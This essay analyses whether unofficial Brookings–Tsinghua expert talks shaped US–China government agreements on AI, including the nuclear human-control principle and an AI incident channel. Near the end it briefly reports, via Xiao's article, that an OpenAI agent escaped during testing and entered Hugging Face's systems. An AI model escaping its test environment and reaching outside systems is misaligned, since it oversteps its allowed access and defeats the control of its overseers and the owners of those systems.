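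Intelligence gathering is another, unintended route for information. The former official assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting intelligence on the Americans, but did not mind, because "we actually want to impart information" and a report through intelligence channels would arrive faster.

### The case for and against unofficial talks

That answer will not satisfy everyone who worries about intelligence collection, because participants cannot control which remarks end up in the report. Hass said on the Brookings podcast that he had encountered doubts about Track II both in government and since leaving it. Sceptics also object that the experts cannot commit their governments to anything, and that years of meetings can turn into talk for its own sake. According to an article in China-US Focus, most participants in the AI dialogues come from foreign policy and the military, and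 few are technical experts or people from industry. Such a group may have useful contacts in government but less to offer on how to test a model.

The talks can also go badly. The former official recalled a discussion of acceptable error rates in which a Chinese participant proposed a safety level of 75 percent. When the Americans objected to a 25 percent risk of an accident, he asked, perhaps jokingly, whether the loss would be "one dead American."

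Edelman accepts that the experts have no authority. On the podcast, he said that Track II could never claim more access than official talks, and that its value lay in offering governments ideas they could disown. He argued that officials do not have time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies of every issue, so they rely on outsiders to explore options. He compared this to a UN group of governmental experts on cybersecurity in which he had taken part, where governments could adopt some of the group's conclusions or disregard them.

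This is a good argument for holding the talks, but it does not show that governments used the results. Another argument for them depends less on whether governments did. According to another article in China-US Focus, a formal AI treaty is unlikely soon, so the most productive military discussions will probably remain unofficial and should focus on practice rather than principles. The former official took the same view of the Thailand series, whose scenarios were meant to show the Chinese that broad principles would not help in a real accident. By that standard, the Lima statement is an odd success to claim, because it is a broad principle without a procedure.

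An earlier set of talks on nuclear weapons gives some idea of what unofficial contact can achieve. *Taking Stock* (Roberts, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes 22 meetings between 2004 and 2019, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. These were Track 1.5 talks, in which serving officials join the experts in a private capacity. Officers from China's nuclear missile force took part, and the topics included AI's effect on strategic stability. A Pentagon agency spent about $5 million on the meetings and withdrew its support after Chinese participation declined and Beijing continued to refuse a regular official dialogue.

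Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general who later advised CISS, nevertheless called the talks "successful and fruitful" because they had deepened understanding on both sides. The Americans had wanted them to lead to official talks. Fifteen years of meetings did not achieve this while Beijing was unwilling, even though far more officials attended them than are known to have attended the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

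## Comparing the experts' proposals with what governments agreed

Participants' memories of their influence are hard to check, but dated documents show who published an idea first. Between January 2024 and September 2026, members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue published several sets of proposals for the two governments. Two of their ideas closely match later agreements, but most of the others have led to nothing so far.

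### What the experts proposed

In January 2024, two months after the Woodside summit, Brookings published *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, in which Ryan Hass and the researcher Graham Webster suggested an agenda for the official talks. They wanted the governments to agree on how rigorously to test military AI before using it. They also suggested sharing data on problems such as disease and climate change, and making the two countries' labels for AI-generated content compatible. For an early success, they proposed a common understanding that only humans can make nuclear launch decisions.

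Hass and Webster also advised against arguing over American export controls or Chinese surveillance, which they thought could turn the talks into a "ritual airing of grievances". The delegations in Geneva, who may not have read the roadmap, did not follow this advice.

The two authors did not mention the experts' dialogue, so their roadmap is not evidence of anything the Chinese team had accepted. A better guide to that is the article that Hass and Colin Kahl published through Brookings on 5 April 2024. They reported that both teams agreed on three principles:

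- Humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons.
- AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control.
- Their use should follow the law of war, especially the rules of distinction (attacking only military targets) and proportionality (not causing civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain).

Hass and Kahl then urged the governments to discuss military AI, attacks on critical infrastructure such as hospitals and dams, the use of AI to develop dangerous pathogens, and deepfakes. They also asked which channels the governments should use to clarify their intentions when a fake video made in one country spreads in the other.

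CISS published its own interim report a day later, covering the same nine rounds. It lists shared concerns about unpredictable systems, biased algorithms and misuse by hackers and terrorists, but does not mention nuclear weapons. The Chinese experts may have accepted the nuclear principle in private and preferred not to announce it before their government did, or they may have considered the agreement less settled than the Americans did. The published evidence from before Lima that the experts agreed on this point comes from the American side.

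Later papers are more detailed. In a joint paper with Sisson, Kahl listed eight measures for the two governments to explore. The paper also includes replies by Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian, and CISS posted Xiao's part on 18 November 2025. The CISS collection by Xiao and colleagues followed in June 2026, and Xiao published another article that September.

### What became of the proposals

The experts kept much of their work private, so they may have discussed some of these ideas well before publishing them.

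| Proposal | First known publication by the experts | Official outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | January 2024 | Lima statement, 16 November 2024 |
| Testing standards for military AI | January 2024 | None announced, though Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models |
| Sharing data on disease and climate | January 2024 | None announced |
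| Compatible labels for AI-generated content | January 2024 | None announced |
| Human oversight of AI-enabled weapons | December 2020 as a question, April 2024 as shared ground | Bessent reported an agreement on 20 November 2026; China has not confirmed it |
| Applying the law of war to AI-enabled weapons | December 2020 as a question, April 2024 as shared ground | None announced |
| Protecting critical infrastructure | April 2024 | None announced |
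| Keeping AI from helping people make pathogens | April 2024 | Bessent announced plans in May 2026 for a protocol on non-state actors; no text is public |
| Handling political deepfakes | April 2024 | None announced |
| Handling or reporting AI incidents | April 2024 for military AI, May 2026 for AI more broadly | Incident channel, September 2026 |
| Advance notice of military exercises that use AI | November 2025 | None announced |
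| Human authorization before any use of weapons in routine military encounters | November 2025 | None announced specifically |
| A pledge not to use AI to interfere with nuclear command systems | November 2025 | None announced |
| Extending the Lima statement to other nuclear powers | May 2026 | None announced |

Two of the 14 proposals led to something that both governments have confirmed. Two more have a partial match, for which the main evidence is Bessent's word. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the results of the official talks up to early 2025 "modest" and described the nuclear statement as the most significant of them.

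This low success rate makes the two successes weaker evidence that the experts influenced the governments. Anyone who publishes a long list of sensible proposals will probably see a few of them adopted, even if no official has read the list. The experts may still have had some influence, since governments ignore most of the advice they get.

Kahl said the military proposals are difficult partly because it is hard to tell from the outside whether a drone or a satellite runs on AI. A government would therefore have to reveal a lot to show that it was keeping a promise, which could expose weaknesses or help the other side's spies. This may be why both successes are agreements that neither government has to verify.

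The experts themselves seem to have made little progress on deepfakes. In the June 2026 collection, Dong Ting wrote that disinformation had "barely entered the conversation" in US–China dialogues on AI and usually came up as an accusation. She proposed that the two governments take a few hours to consult and verify before responding politically to a suspicious video.

The Chinese organizers, Xiao and Zhu, did not foresee which subject the governments would agree on first. In late April 2024, they expected agreement to be easier on the social side of AI than on military security, and thought official talks specifically about military AI were unlikely. Less than seven months later, the presidents' most notable agreement on AI was about nuclear weapons. If the Chinese experts were already helping to move Beijing towards that agreement in April, Xiao and Zhu do not seem to have expected the effort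 to succeed so soon, though they were among the people best placed to know.

### The nuclear principle

The United States held the nuclear principle long before any of these papers appeared. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a body set up by Congress, described it as existing American policy. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commission cited a 2020 Pentagon handbook stating that any use of nuclear weapons requires the president's explicit authorization. It recommended that the United States state the principle publicly in the next Nuclear Posture Review, the document in which each new administration sets out its nuclear policy, and press Russia and China to make similar commitments.

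The commission accepted that nobody could verify such commitments but thought they could still help. A country that fears its rival has automated its nuclear forces may feel pressure to do the same, and a credible pledge reduces that pressure.

The United States followed the first recommendation the next year. In July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States committed to human control "consistent with long-standing policy" in their *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022). In its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the U.S. Department of Defense promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2023), the administration sent Congress a classified version of the review in March 2022 and released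 the public version on 27 October.

Kahl was undersecretary of defense for policy from April 2021 to July 2023, according to Brookings' profile page *Colin Kahl*, so he was in office on all of these dates in 2022. He also oversaw the writing of that year's National Defense Strategy. The Defense Department had already published the principle before he led the American experts, and he later credited the dialogue with agreeing on it. The idea may therefore have passed from the government to the experts, who then found that the Chinese team did not object.

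That would still have been useful work. But it would make the American experts messengers for the principle, not its source.

American officials were also proposing the idea to China themselves. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association*, a speech given on 2 June 2023, seven months before Hass and Webster published their roadmap, Sullivan (2023) listed keeping a human in the loop among the measures that the five recognized nuclear powers, including China, could work on together. The Deccan Herald reported that the White House would seek a global accord on the subject. The Japan Times (2024) reported that on 2 May 2024, less than two weeks before the Geneva meeting, Paul Dean of the State Department publicly urged China and Russia to match the commitment that the Americans, British and French had made.

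Dean had already discussed the subject with one of the dialogue's founders, Chris Meserole, who was then at Brookings. The Arms Control Association's conference program (2023) lists both men on a panel about AI in nuclear command and control on the day of Sullivan's speech. This is one of the few documented links between the dialogue and an official who worked on the nuclear principle. But Dean's government had announced the policy the year before, so he did not need Meserole to convince him of it. At most, Meserole could have told him how Chinese experts were likely to respond.

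Because China was the side that changed its position at Lima, evidence of the dialogue's influence would have to come from Beijing. CISS sends summary reports to the government and, according to its profile in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, does commissioned research for several ministries, including the Foreign Ministry, which led the Chinese delegation in Geneva. It is not publicly known whether any of this work recommended the nuclear principle.

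In the same collection, Qi Haotian, a security scholar at Peking University and a member of the CISS team, wrote that Track II dialogues on military AI had already had "tangible policy impact". He gave no example. He then called for breaking through "bureaucratic barriers" so that the experts' findings could reach military decision-makers, which suggests that much of their work had not reached them.

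The strongest textual argument for the experts' influence is the Lima statement's narrow scope. The American commitments of 2022 cover both a nuclear decision and the actions that inform it, including some of the analysis that a president relies on. The Lima statement covers only the decision, as does the principle that Hass and Kahl said the experts had agreed on. The Lima statement is therefore closer to the experts' principle than to the American commitments.

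This resemblance has simpler explanations than the experts' influence. The NSCAI had already used a similarly narrow version in 2021, when it recommended that only humans authorize the use of nuclear weapons while AI helps with early warning. American negotiators would also have had an obvious reason to drop the more demanding part, since Beijing was reluctant. Distinctive details in common would be stronger evidence of influence, but the Lima statement shares none with the experts' work.

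Others made the same suggestion. In February 2024, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another American think tank, told Axios that a nuclear pledge was "not a huge sacrifice" but would have symbolic value (*What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like*, 2024). In RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), published a week after the Geneva meeting, Manoj Harjani proposed the topic for future talks, citing the State Department's appeal to China.

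### The incident channel

The idea of an incident channel developed more gradually and was not in Hass and Webster's roadmap. In April 2024, CISS reported that the experts' working group on scenarios would try to establish "crisis control and emergency response mechanisms" for military AI. Kahl's November 2025 list included a shared classification of incidents and standard procedures for communicating when an AI-enabled military system has unintended effects.

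The governments' channel covers serious AI incidents in general, so Xiao's proposals match it more closely. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (aisafetychina) reports that she called for communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents on 12 May 2026, just before Trump arrived in Beijing. On 3 September, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) suggested starting with "designated AI emergency contact points" between government agencies, which she thought could develop over time into a fuller crisis communication system. The presidents announced the channel three weeks later.

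The timing is less impressive given that the United States proposed the channel. On 20 September, after a day of talks with the Chinese in New York, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Xiao's article could have helped only if it influenced Bessent's team or made Beijing more willing to accept an American idea. She also wrote that Beijing had not yet publicly set out a clear agenda for the talks and that many of the proposed topics were therefore coming from the United States, which makes it harder to argue that the idea began in Beijing.

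Officials could have thought of such a channel without a Track II dialogue, because the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow is a famous precedent. Dong recalls that during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, one message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to President John F. Kennedy took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode. The two governments agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963. Qi also cites the Cold War hotlines in his essay.

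In Qi's version of the idea, the channel would establish whether a reported problem is real, local, faked or spreading, and leave the question of blame for later. He also lists what each side should be able to send quickly: the time window, the affected sector, its confidence about who was responsible, any signs of faking, and what it has done to contain the problem. The governments have not yet published an alert form with these five items. If they do, it would be much better evidence that they drew on the experts' proposals than the fact that both groups wanted a channel.

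### Other possible sources

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue was also only one of several possible sources of such ideas. Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025) noted in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* that the number of Track II dialogues had grown alongside the official steps. In her September article, Xiao wrote that experts were already discussing many of the technical issues around misuse by non-state actors, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats. The one forum she named was the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings for leading AI scientists from China and Western countries. If the official talks produce a protocol on non-state actors, crediting those scientists will be at least as plausible as crediting the Brookings team.

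Chinese experts outside CISS also wanted an incident channel, so Chinese officials could get advice on the subject from more than one source. On 14 May 2026, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University called for incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning, according to aisafetychina.

The Arms Control Association (2023) claims a different line of influence for the nuclear principle. Michael Klare, a senior fellow there, organized a consultation with the NSCAI in 2020 and urged it to stress human control over nuclear decisions. According to the association, the commission adopted the association's recommendations and in turn influenced the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The association has as much reason to claim credit as Kahl does, but its account is more specific. It names a meeting, a recommendation and the documents that followed, but does not explain why China agreed.

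The NSCAI's report also contains one of the clearest signs that unofficial talks affected official thinking. In a footnote, the commission wrote that Chinese experts had actively participated in several Track II dialogues on the safety of military AI over the previous year, "potentially signaling a desire" for official talks. It cited this as a reason for Washington to seek a formal dialogue with Beijing. The commission did not name the dialogues, but the Brookings and Tsinghua teams met twice in 2020, so theirs may well have been among them. Here the unofficial talks gave Washington evidence that the Chinese were willing to talk, rather than a proposal the experts had worked out.

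Public events may explain more about the 2026 agreements than any of the dialogues do. MacCarthy and Schonander date the turning point to 7 April, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. Trump and Xi met in Beijing five weeks later. Before the trip, according to Hass and Chan, Treasury officials said the two leaders would discuss AI and threats from non-state actors.

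Such events could also have influenced the experts and the officials separately. In her September article, Xiao argued for better communication partly because of an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A Chinese model helped contain it. Bessent's team could have drawn the same lesson from the incident without reading her article.
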